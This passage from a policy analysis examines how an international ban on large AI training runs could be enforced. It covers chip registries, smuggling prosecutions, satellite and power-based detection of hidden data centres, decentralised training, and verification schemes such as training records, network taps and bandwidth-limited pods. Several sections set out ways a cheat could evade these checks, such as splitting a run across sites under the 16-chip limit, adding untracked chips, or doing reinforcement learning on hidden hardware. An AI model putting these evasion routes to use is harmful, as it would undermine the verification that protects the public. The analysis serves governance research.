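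This is much closer to what a scaling ban would need, but the threshold is too high for a strict ban. 758 H100s running at half speed would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The legal basis may also be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had previously advised that renting out computing power was outside its rules, and had asked Congress for a new law.

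The rules have also been unstable. The Biden administration wrote a worldwide licensing rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and didn't replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, data centres that Chinese companies could rent multiplied, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. Officials clarified in May 2026 that Chinese-owned companies needed licences wherever they were located, but data centres that already held unlicensed chips could keep using them until further notice, as Hogan Lovells explains. A registry would be very hard to repair after an eighteen-month lapse, because each record depends on the earlier ones.

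### What the smuggling cases show

Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. US officials suspect that more than 115,000 chips have been smuggled, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. These figures are too far apart to establish much more than that smuggling happens on a large scale.

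The biggest prosecution involves Super Micro, one of Nvidia's largest customers. Prosecutors allege that people at the company, including a co-founder, arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building AI data centres in Thailand. They say the servers went to China, and that the conspirators fooled compliance officers by using a hairdryer to peel stickers off genuine machines and putting them on dummy servers. According to Engadget, officials believe Nvidia should have noticed that OBON didn't have the 100 megawatts of data centre space it needed. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan was not a red flag. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* puts the value of the servers allegedly routed to China at $510 million, so the scale of the diversion is unclear.

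Both tricks would be harder under a good registry. A dummy server has no chip to sign a message, so inspectors would have caught it if they had asked for a signature instead of reading a sticker. A regulator that had to approve the building before the sale would have asked about the electricity. GZERO Media adds that Nvidia and Super Micro often left inspections to local salespeople, who had an obvious incentive not to look closely.

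Other cases are smaller. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* describes a ring that replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people in connection with 74 servers worth about $40 million, and in October American agents arrested a man in connection with another $300 million of chips.

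Together these cases come to about $3 billion, using the higher figure for Super Micro. At roughly $31,000 per H100, the price implied by the draft treaty's 16-chip limit, that would buy fewer than 100,000 chips, only a third of the lowest independent estimate. The comparison is crude because newer chips offer more computing power for the money. Either prosecutors have found a small part of the smuggling or the estimates are too high.

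Chip smuggling may be easier to stop under a treaty with China than under export controls. Chinese vendors can legally sell smuggled chips at home, and GZERO Media reports that universities and research institutes have bought them openly. If China had signed the ban, the trade would be illegal there as well as in the exporting country. But a government that wanted to cheat could help the smugglers.

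### Legal purchases and rented computing

Reuters reports that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But Feith testified in June that China had received no H200s as of April, perhaps because Beijing wanted its companies to buy from Huawei. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) calculate in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that the January rule could allow as many as 2 million sales.

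Rented computing power is harder to add up. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to The Korea Times, but that share doesn't measure how many advanced chips they use. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that a White House adviser said the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. The chips in such a data centre may have been exported legally, and a registry that recorded only their owner and address would show nothing wrong. The registry would also have to record who was renting the chips, which the November rule now requires exporters to find out. That rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States.

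### Chips made in China

American control over ASML's machines and TSMC's chips restrains China only until China can make good enough chips itself. China is still well behind. Feith cites estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of American production, and that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. But Huawei has moved its next chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei hardware, according to The Standard.

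Huang has argued that export controls encourage China to become self-sufficient in chips by creating demand for Chinese ones. Feith replies that China pursued self-sufficiency long before the controls, and came to dominate industries such as solar panels and batteries without facing similar restrictions. Feith is probably right that selling China better tools would speed up its progress. But a permanent ban has to last for decades, so a delay of five or ten years, however useful, isn't enough.

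Huawei's share is small, but even the lower estimate of its output is enough for a cluster larger than the one that trained Grok 4.

So an agreement that bound China would also need to put Chinese chip factories on the register, along with their equipment suppliers and memory makers. Outsiders can't fill in those records. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration estimated Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If China declared 200,000 and the true number were 800,000, the register would be missing 600,000 chips from the start. To check the declaration, inspectors would need access to the factories' production records, and probably to the factories themselves.

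The declarations would also have to cover chips that China obtained illegally. At present, a Chinese company that admitted to owning smuggled chips would risk exposing its suppliers and losing future shipments. An amnesty would make honest declarations more likely, but American officials would have to let the smugglers' customers keep the chips, at least under inspection.

### How many missing chips would matter

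Export controls can succeed even if some chips are smuggled, because their purpose is to keep the United States ahead of China. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the United States has between 9 and 12 times as much AI computing power as China. Smuggling narrows that lead but does not necessarily end it.

For a ban on any single large training run, the share of chips that governments track matters much less than the number they miss. A registry that covered 99% of American production in 2026 would still miss about 230,000 H100-equivalents. The lowest estimate of smuggled chips is 290,000. If someone could connect them all and run them at half speed, they would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two hours and the looser limit of 10^27 in 80 days. Inspectors would therefore have some time to find the cluster under the looser limit, but almost none under the treaty's. Even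 1,600 missing chips, less than a hundredth of 1% of a year's American production, could exceed the treaty's limit in about two weeks.

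## Finding computing power that nobody has declared

A registry can show that chips are missing, but somebody still has to find them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, finding chips that people already own and haven't declared is one of three jobs involved in any ban enforced through hardware. Governments also have to make sure that new chips go only to monitored buildings, and to stop the owners of monitored chips from running forbidden training.

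Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals under these headings and found that the proposals focused more on supervising known chips than on finding unknown ones. They then asked how well each task could still be done as the compute needed for a violation falls.

As the limit falls, the search for hidden chips fails first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and inspectors have more such buildings to rule out. Supervising known chips gets more expensive but not much harder in principle, because inspectors watch each chip individually and can cut the power to a whole building as a last resort. Tracking new chips also remains feasible, since so few factories make them. A low enough limit would eventually make a secret chip factory practical, but the factory would still be bigger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

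If governments could track every new chip from the day an agreement began, they would need only one successful search for undeclared chips. No new chips could reach a hidden cluster, and the ones it already had would eventually wear out. But this assumes that governments let inspectors in, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also leave out gaming cards and ordinary processors.

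### How much a hidden cluster could do

A cluster's size determines how long a forbidden run would take. If n H100-equivalents run at half their peak speed, a run of C FLOP takes C ÷ (n × 5 × 10^14) seconds.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 5.6 hours | 4 months | 8 months |
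| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 2.3 days | 3 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 23 days | 32 years | 63 years |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | under 8 months | 317 years | 634 years |

Training Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, if its chips ran at half speed. A government enforcing a limit of 10^27 would therefore have a long time to find a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips before it broke the rules. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, the same cluster could break them within three days. Even 100 chips, which would cost about $3 million at the price used earlier, would reach that limit in under eight months.

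### What gives a data centre away

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and cooling equipment is the main visible difference between a data centre and a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit on about 2,000 square metres but need an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, which would be unusual for such a small building. In an American survey they cite, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

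A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, the long boxes also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary commercial air conditioning, so it would not look unusual in a satellite image.

The evidence for a cut-off near 10 megawatts comes from a data centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small number of sites, and because the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real cut-off could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

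Much larger sites are easier to find. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a Nebraska data centre with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI based the estimate on satellite images, cooling equipment, regulatory filings and what is known about the chips. It expects the site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents in 2028 with 395 megawatts. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents rather than 10,000. So even if satellite images still revealed every site above 10 megawatts, the largest cluster they could miss would more than double in computing capacity.

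Electricity records can also help find undeclared data centres, if the utility hands them over. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, but at 10 megawatts the number of sites to check is still manageable. A 2023 study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above that level worldwide, though this was probably an undercount. At 100 kilowatts there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of American businesses use about as much. A site that generated its own power wouldn't appear in the records at all.

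Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government hiding a data center can close its airspace. Ground sensors might pick up the vibration of cooling machinery in an underground site, if inspectors already knew roughly where to put them. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little about a single hidden cluster, because most of the data in a training run never leaves the building.

### Chips with an owner but no address

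Sales records, building permits and informants can lead inspectors to sites that satellites would miss. These sources also become less useful as sites shrink, because a small site employs fewer people and leaves less paperwork.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's chip counts to show how much public information reveals. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had attributed 15.7 million to particular companies, but it had identified the buildings for only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. Its search concentrated on the largest sites, so a wider effort would find more. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that data centres under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

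The ownership figures are also less precise than they seem. For Nvidia's largest customers, Epoch AI combined company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending, and did not locate individual chips. This method is sensible for studying an industry, but an inspector needs the serial number and location of each chip.

Most of the world's AI compute would probably be easy to bring into a registry. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, and large public companies would have a lot to lose by lying about their chips. The 4.5 million chips without a named owner in Epoch AI's count would be harder to register. About 1.12 million of these are in China. The other 3.36 million belong to customers that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* labels "Other", a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

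Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound isn't very secure, since the estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) for chips smuggled into China alone ranges up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

A million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt and be very hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 100,000 would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if the owner conceals them carefully. Someone with a million undeclared chips would do better to spread them across many buildings, as long as the chips could still train one model together.

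### Why training normally happens in one place

In the simplest kind of large training run, every machine holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After each batch, the machines average their gradients, which are the proposed changes to the weights, so the copies stay identical. The gradients have one number for every weight, and a long run goes through hundreds of thousands of batches.

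Modern data centres handle this with links of at least 400 gigabits per second. A home internet connection can typically upload at about 60 megabits per second, several thousand times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long DeepSeek-V3 would take to train over home connections. The model has 671 billion parameters at 32 bits each, so every exchange would take about eight days. Training requires about 235,000 exchanges, which would take around 5,000 years.

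Newer training methods send far less data between sites. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. This cuts communication by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of quality. Other methods send less precise numbers, or send the most important changes first and the rest later. Sites can also exchange one part of the model while they continue training, so the chips don't sit idle. Another approach divides the model between sites, so no site needs enough memory to hold all of it.

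Training across many sites is less efficient because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them discards some of what each has learned. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one data centre to get the same result.

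### How large decentralised runs have become

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish a company spreading a training run over several of its own clusters from a community of contributors pooling their machines, two situations that policy discussions often confuse. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates the company version with a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Inspectors would easily find those sites. Community projects are harder to spot from above, but so far they have been much smaller.

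INTELLECT-1, a community-trained model with 10 billion parameters, took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the largest such pre-training runs as of the end of 2025 used no more than about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute behind Grok 4. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, had predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. Covenant-72B was still in training then, and its developers published the results in 2026. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that it has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It roughly matched Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model.

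Covenant-72B was far from the frontier, but training it took nearly half the compute that the draft treaty would allow for any model. That was 48 times the threshold above which the treaty would require official approval.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because small developers won't be able to gather enough chips. It considers slow connections a lesser problem.

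Epoch AI uses two precedents to estimate how large decentralised networks could become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. An AI network with that much effective computing power could complete a 2 × 10^25 FLOP run in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of infrastructure, and the same money would buy an AI data centre capable of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that today's decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

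A volunteer computing network could break a strict ban without matching the compute of a frontier training run. A network with Folding@home's peak capacity would pass 10^24 FLOP in five days. It would have to recruit in public, so it would be easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to stop if the volunteers lived in dozens of countries. A secret run would need one organisation to control all the sites.

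### Hiding one run across many small sites

Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large covert run, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres. The draft treaty sets a much lower threshold, requiring registration above 16 H100-equivalents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the treaty's authors work, has since found a weakness in that rule.

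MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the treaty already covers separate groups of chips if their owner links them to work together. Proving that they are linked is difficult. An inspector might find one small site that would be legal on its own, and the owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. The treaty's drafters had also assumed that ordinary internet connections were too slow to link chips in this way.

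Rahman, who works at MIRI, tested that assumption with a computer model of decentralised training. In the model, a well-funded developer uses ordinary internet speeds and keeps every site under the 16-chip limit. The estimated hardware cost of an illegal run is about $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. At 10^25, training this way costs about three times as much as training in one place.

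These figures make large secret runs look more productive than they would be. Rahman adjusts for this with a formula that amounts to:

effective compute = operations performed × η × χ

Here η (eta) is the share of compute left after losses from working across slow connections, and χ (chi) corrects for training a model of the wrong size. A small site can hold only a fairly small model, and training that model on more data eventually helps little. The product of the two factors is about 0.78 in the 10^24 case, so most of the work is useful, but only about 0.08 in the 10^26 case. In the larger case, the developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model no better than one from an efficient run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre.

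Splitting up a run is therefore a cheap way around the draft treaty's limit, and a very wasteful way to reach the frontier.

How long a cheat would be willing to wait matters too. A training run that takes too long is pointless, because someone who starts later with better chips, better methods or more money will finish first. Rahman uses the formula T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I), where T is the longest sensible training time in years and the three terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes a treaty would slow yearly improvement to 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for investment, which raises T to about two years. A ban that slowed the field would thus make slow, secret training more worthwhile, though a longer run would also give investigators more time to find it.

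The estimate for 10^24 FLOP is fairly believable, since Covenant-72B has already been trained with about half that amount. The estimates for larger amounts are much less reliable. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number of copies. Rahman's model also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and that no site falls behind. Rahman considers the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

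### MIRI's proposed memory limit

Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site under the existing limit on computing speed can still hold a large model. MIRI therefore proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its speed is under the limit. To stay under the memory limit, a developer would have to train a smaller model or divide it between sites, and either choice wastes compute.

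MIRI's April post estimated that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Rahman's full paper, published in May, gives a smaller cost increase of about 50% for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The burden on other people would be light, because most research workstations and standard AI servers have far less memory than the limit.

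However, the memory limit does little to enforce the draft treaty's own 10^24 threshold, because Rahman's cheapest way past that threshold uses sites that would already comply with the limit.

MIRI also expects informants to expose a large secret network, because technicians would have to visit "tens of thousands" of sites. Rahman's paper gives much lower figures, from a few sites for 10^24 FLOP to several hundred for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B and several thousand for 10^26. A project with hundreds of sites would still be hard to keep secret, and spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips would probably attract attention. But a handful of trusted employees could maintain a few sites, and $1.6 million is an unremarkable equipment budget for a technology company.

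Rahman rates the main countermeasures as follows. These are judgements, since nobody has tried them against a real secret network.

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
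| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

A chip registry works well partly because decentralised training is inefficient. A developer needs more chips than for an ordinary run, so more chips have to be unaccounted for. But location checks don't work on many chips already in use, and newer training methods can mix old and new hardware. A developer could therefore add old, untracked chips to a declared cluster to push a run over the limit.

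Nuclear arms control offers a useful precedent for inspections. Under the treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia allowed each other 18 inspections a year. One inspected site might contain evidence about other sites. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because some newer training methods can continue after losing a few sites.

### Whether phones and laptops could replace AI chips

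All these measures depend on AI chips being different from ordinary computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling computing in general. According to the same paper, governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade if decentralised training keeps growing.

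For now, Mueller's argument goes too far. Phones and laptops have little memory and slow connections, so a large group of them is much less useful for training than their combined speed suggests. Even the biggest decentralised runs have relied on AI chips, as Astral Codex Ten points out. Plan A estimates that one frontier run would need 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which is a reasonable answer to the fear that a ban would require a licence for every laptop.

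But that estimate is also for a frontier training run. If such a run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit is 500 times lower. Dividing Plan A's figure by 500 gives 0.01% to 0.02% of the world's devices, or 100,000 to 200,000 machines for every billion in use. This is a rough figure because efficiency changes with the size of the network, and nobody has shown that ordinary phones and laptops can train a model on that scale. The closest example Epoch AI gives is a 7.5-billion-parameter model that the company Pluralis trained on a volunteer network, using a method that lets machines with little memory take part.

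## Checking what known chips are used for

After a data centre is registered, inspectors still have to find out what its chips are doing. A scaling ban that permits inference would let the owner answer customers' requests on machines that could also train a forbidden model. Both jobs consist mostly of the same multiplications and additions.

Inspectors don't have to identify every calculation, though. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the owner shows what the chips did for most of the time, and inspectors check that the unexplained remainder is too small for a forbidden run. The lower the threshold for a forbidden run, the more the owner has to account for. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would use 63% of a year's capacity, so the owner would have to account for only about 37%. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft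 treaty's limit, would use less than 0.1%, so the owner would have to account for more than 99.9%.

### Shavit's 2023 design

Many later proposals build on Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. The paper's design has three parts.

The first is on the chip. At random moments, built-in software pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The chip also computes a hash of the copy, a short string that works like a fingerprint. The owner keeps the copy, and inspectors collect only the hash. Anyone who has the copy can recompute the hash, but nobody can work out the weights from the hash.

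The second part is a training record, in which the owner stores each run's settings, its training data in order, and full copies of the weights at intervals. An inspector who finds a hash on a chip can demand the record of the run that produced it. To test the record, the two sides take one saved copy of the weights, repeat the next stretch of training, and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy. The two never match exactly because of tiny variations in the hardware. Repeating a few randomly chosen stretches takes far less computing than repeating the whole run.

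The record of a training run is checked on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides have examined and that has no connection to the outside world. The inspector learns whether the record is genuine and whether the run broke the rules, without seeing the weights or the data.

The third part is a chip registry. Inspectors choose chips from it at random, check their serial numbers and stored hashes, and look for signs of tampering.

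Shavit estimates how many inspections this would take, assuming a limit of 10^25 FLOP and 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a violation within a month of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The calculation covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because a run that barely exceeds it leaves too little evidence. The draft treaty's lower limit would require about 2,300 inspectors, because the number of inspections rises as the limit falls. The world also already has about twice as many AI chips as Shavit assumed.

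The design also deals with an owner who reports one long training run as several short ones. Every run would have to start from random weights generated by an agreed formula, so inspectors could tell if a run had started from an earlier model instead.

Shavit left several problems open. Nobody has a proven way to rule out a fake record that passes the tests. Owners could make faking harder by committing to their training data in advance, but they can't do this for some reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training. There is also no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing something else, such as modelling the climate, so some chips would need an exemption.

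### What later proposals offer

Researchers have since worked out other ways to check a data centre, most of which reveal less or need less new technology. The timings below come mainly from Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates and assume that governments make a serious effort.

| Method | What the inspector sees | What it can prove | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Chips, cables and staff | Nobody has moved or rewired the chips | Few | Now |
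| Reading the code | Code and possibly weights | Nearly everything about a job | Very many | Now, if the owner agrees |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees reveal | Possible violations of any rule | Some | Soon |
| Power measurements | Electricity use over time | Work resembles an approved pattern | Code, temporarily | Under 2 years |
| Network taps | Traffic, or only its hashes | Declared work matches the traffic | Few, if the device is secure | Still a design |
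| Re-running declared work | A test result | The declared work really happened | Weights and data, if the test site leaks | 1 to 5 years |
| Limits on links | Cables and switches | Groups of chips can't easily train together | Very few | Under 2 years |
| Licences on chips | Licence requests and signed records | Chips had permission to run | Few, but sabotage is possible | 2 to 5 years |

### Inspectors and employees

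Inspectors with more access can rely less on immature technology. If they could read all the code, they would need no new hardware, but they would see a company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart think governments might one day guard this information as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Cameras, which data centres already have, reveal much less. They can show that nobody has replaced a chip or changed a cable, but not what the chips are calculating.

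Employees know things about how chips are used that cameras can't record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary espionage. A large AI project would be hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. The published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini.

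A government could instead use a small, carefully vetted team, and it may need fewer people as AI takes over engineering work. But whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, and they can also expose attempts to cheat the technical checks. Any early agreement would probably rely heavily on them.

### Measuring power and network traffic

A power meter might distinguish training from inference because training often works the chips harder. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses 40% of a chip's peak speed and inference uses 20%. But an owner could slow training down until it looked like inference. Training would then take twice as long, which a determined government might accept.

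Scher and Thiergart suggest a stricter version. Inspectors would first read the code while the chips did approved work, and record the pattern of power use and network traffic. After that they would need only the measurements, and would ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. Someone cheating would have to imitate a much narrower range of patterns, although nobody knows how stable the patterns would be over time.

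Sensors also have a margin of error. According to Baker and colleagues, keeping it small might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of new devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. They think sensors are best suited to the early years of an agreement, because a small unexplained share of computing matters more as chips and algorithms improve. That is a serious drawback for a ban meant to last decades.

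Network taps record the data that passes through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent design. Taps would cover every link between a data centre and the outside world and send the inspector only hashes of the traffic. The inspector could later choose any hash, and the owner would supply the data behind it to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

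The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Optical splitters copy the light in a fibre, so the owner can confirm that the inspector receives only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design wouldn't stop a forbidden run inside the data centre, but it would make the resulting model hard to get out unnoticed.

### Re-running declared work

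Shavit's method of repeating part of a job also works for inference. An inspector runs a recorded request through the declared model and checks whether the answer matches the recorded one. Apart from reading the code, this gives some of the strongest evidence available, because it shows which model did the work and roughly how much computing it needed.

But somebody has to put the weights into a machine that the other side can test. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a neutral data centre for this. The countries in an agreement would build and guard it together. They could test each other's models there, and only the results would leave the building.

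Even a genuine record may not account for all the computing. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that would take 10^25 FLOP without repetition might take 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors who couldn't tell this repetition from other work couldn't account for 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the draft treaty's limit.

Harack and colleagues conclude that countries cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. They think companies could design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to become common. Other experts are less confident, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates for hardware-based checks that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

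Five years is therefore a reasonable target, but the work could take longer, especially since serious effort has barely begun. Baker and colleagues found that most of the open technical problems were getting little or no attention in early 2025. They identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, and another $2 million to $10 million expected for this kind of hardware.

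### Why limits on communication slow training

Another approach is to let operators run whatever they like on their chips but make it hard to train a large model across many of them. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of chips, called pods, with links that stay fast inside each pod but are very slow between pods.

This works because training moves far more data than inference. Pods that train one model together have to exchange gradients for all its weights after each batch, just as separate sites do. During inference, a pod only receives questions and sends back answers. Scher and Thiergart compare the two for Llama 3.1 405B, using pods of 128 H100s:

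- Training: 405 billion numbers × 2 bytes, every 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.
- Inference: 40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits ≈ 85 kilobytes per second.

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. The gap shrinks if developers use methods that make training across many sites practical. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them to a hundredth of their size. Training would then need 13.1 megabytes per second, about 150 times the figure for inference. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, which leaves enough bandwidth for text but would make even this low-bandwidth training about 100 times slower.

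Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code or weights. They might also have to shield each pod against hidden radio transmitters.

The limit would interfere with some permitted work. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days, so owners would need a fast connection periodically, perhaps every 48 hours. Models that produce images or video might not work at all. A government that left the agreement could also easily undo the limit by reconnecting the cables. Scher and Thiergart think a rule meant to last for decades would need something more permanent.

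Slow links between pods also don't prevent training inside a single pod. A pod of 128 H100s running at half its peak speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months. Pods this size could help enforce a limit near the frontier, but enforcing the draft treaty would require much smaller ones.

### A company's estimate of the penalty

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates that secretly training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as long, or 350 times as many chips. Its central estimates are between 1,000 and 10,000 times. The company is developing a system of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

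In Lucid's design, each pod is a rack of 72 Nvidia chips limited to 1 gigabit per second, a thousand times the limit Scher and Thiergart suggest. Much of the penalty comes from other factors. A model that large wouldn't fit in one pod's memory during training, so it would have to be split across pods that constantly exchange data. A router would also send each incoming request to a random pod, which makes it hard for one pod to pass work to another.

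The 350-fold figure comes from an analysis by an AI research tool, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it. The figure also assumes that auditors decide at random which pods share a router. If the owner could decide, Lucid Computing calculates that the penalty might fall to about 25-fold. That would still deter most companies, but perhaps not a government with spare chips.

The estimate covers only the pre-training of models larger than the pods are designed to serve. It leaves out smaller models, fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning inside a single pod. At the speed Lucid assumes, one pod would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 40 days without exchanging data with other pods.

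### Why reinforcement learning is harder to catch

In reinforcement learning, a model has to attempt each task many times before the developer can reward the good attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, and it takes up most of the computing. Joshua Clymer therefore argues in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that limits on communication might hardly slow this kind of training.

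Clymer worries that a developer could produce the attempts on monitored chips and adjust the weights on a much smaller number of undeclared ones. The two groups would have to exchange some data, but the developer could limit this exchange by discarding most attempts, which teach the model little, and by letting the monitored chips work for hours with slightly outdated weights. Clymer supposes that 5% of a country's computing power might be hidden. He notes that intelligence agencies' past counts of hidden weapons had a median error of about 15%.

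This doesn't contradict Lucid's estimate, which is about pre-training a much larger model. It does mean that a data centre could be quite good for improving an existing model even if it is very poor for pre-training a new one. How much that matters depends on how much reinforcement learning can improve a model's abilities.

Clymer describes three stricter checks and thinks any one of them would probably make training with current methods impractical:

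- Inspectors account for more than 95% of the computing or memory in use.
- Owners wipe the chips' memory every few minutes and reload only approved models.
- Inspectors re-run answers so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could hide other data, compared with about 1% in current prototypes.

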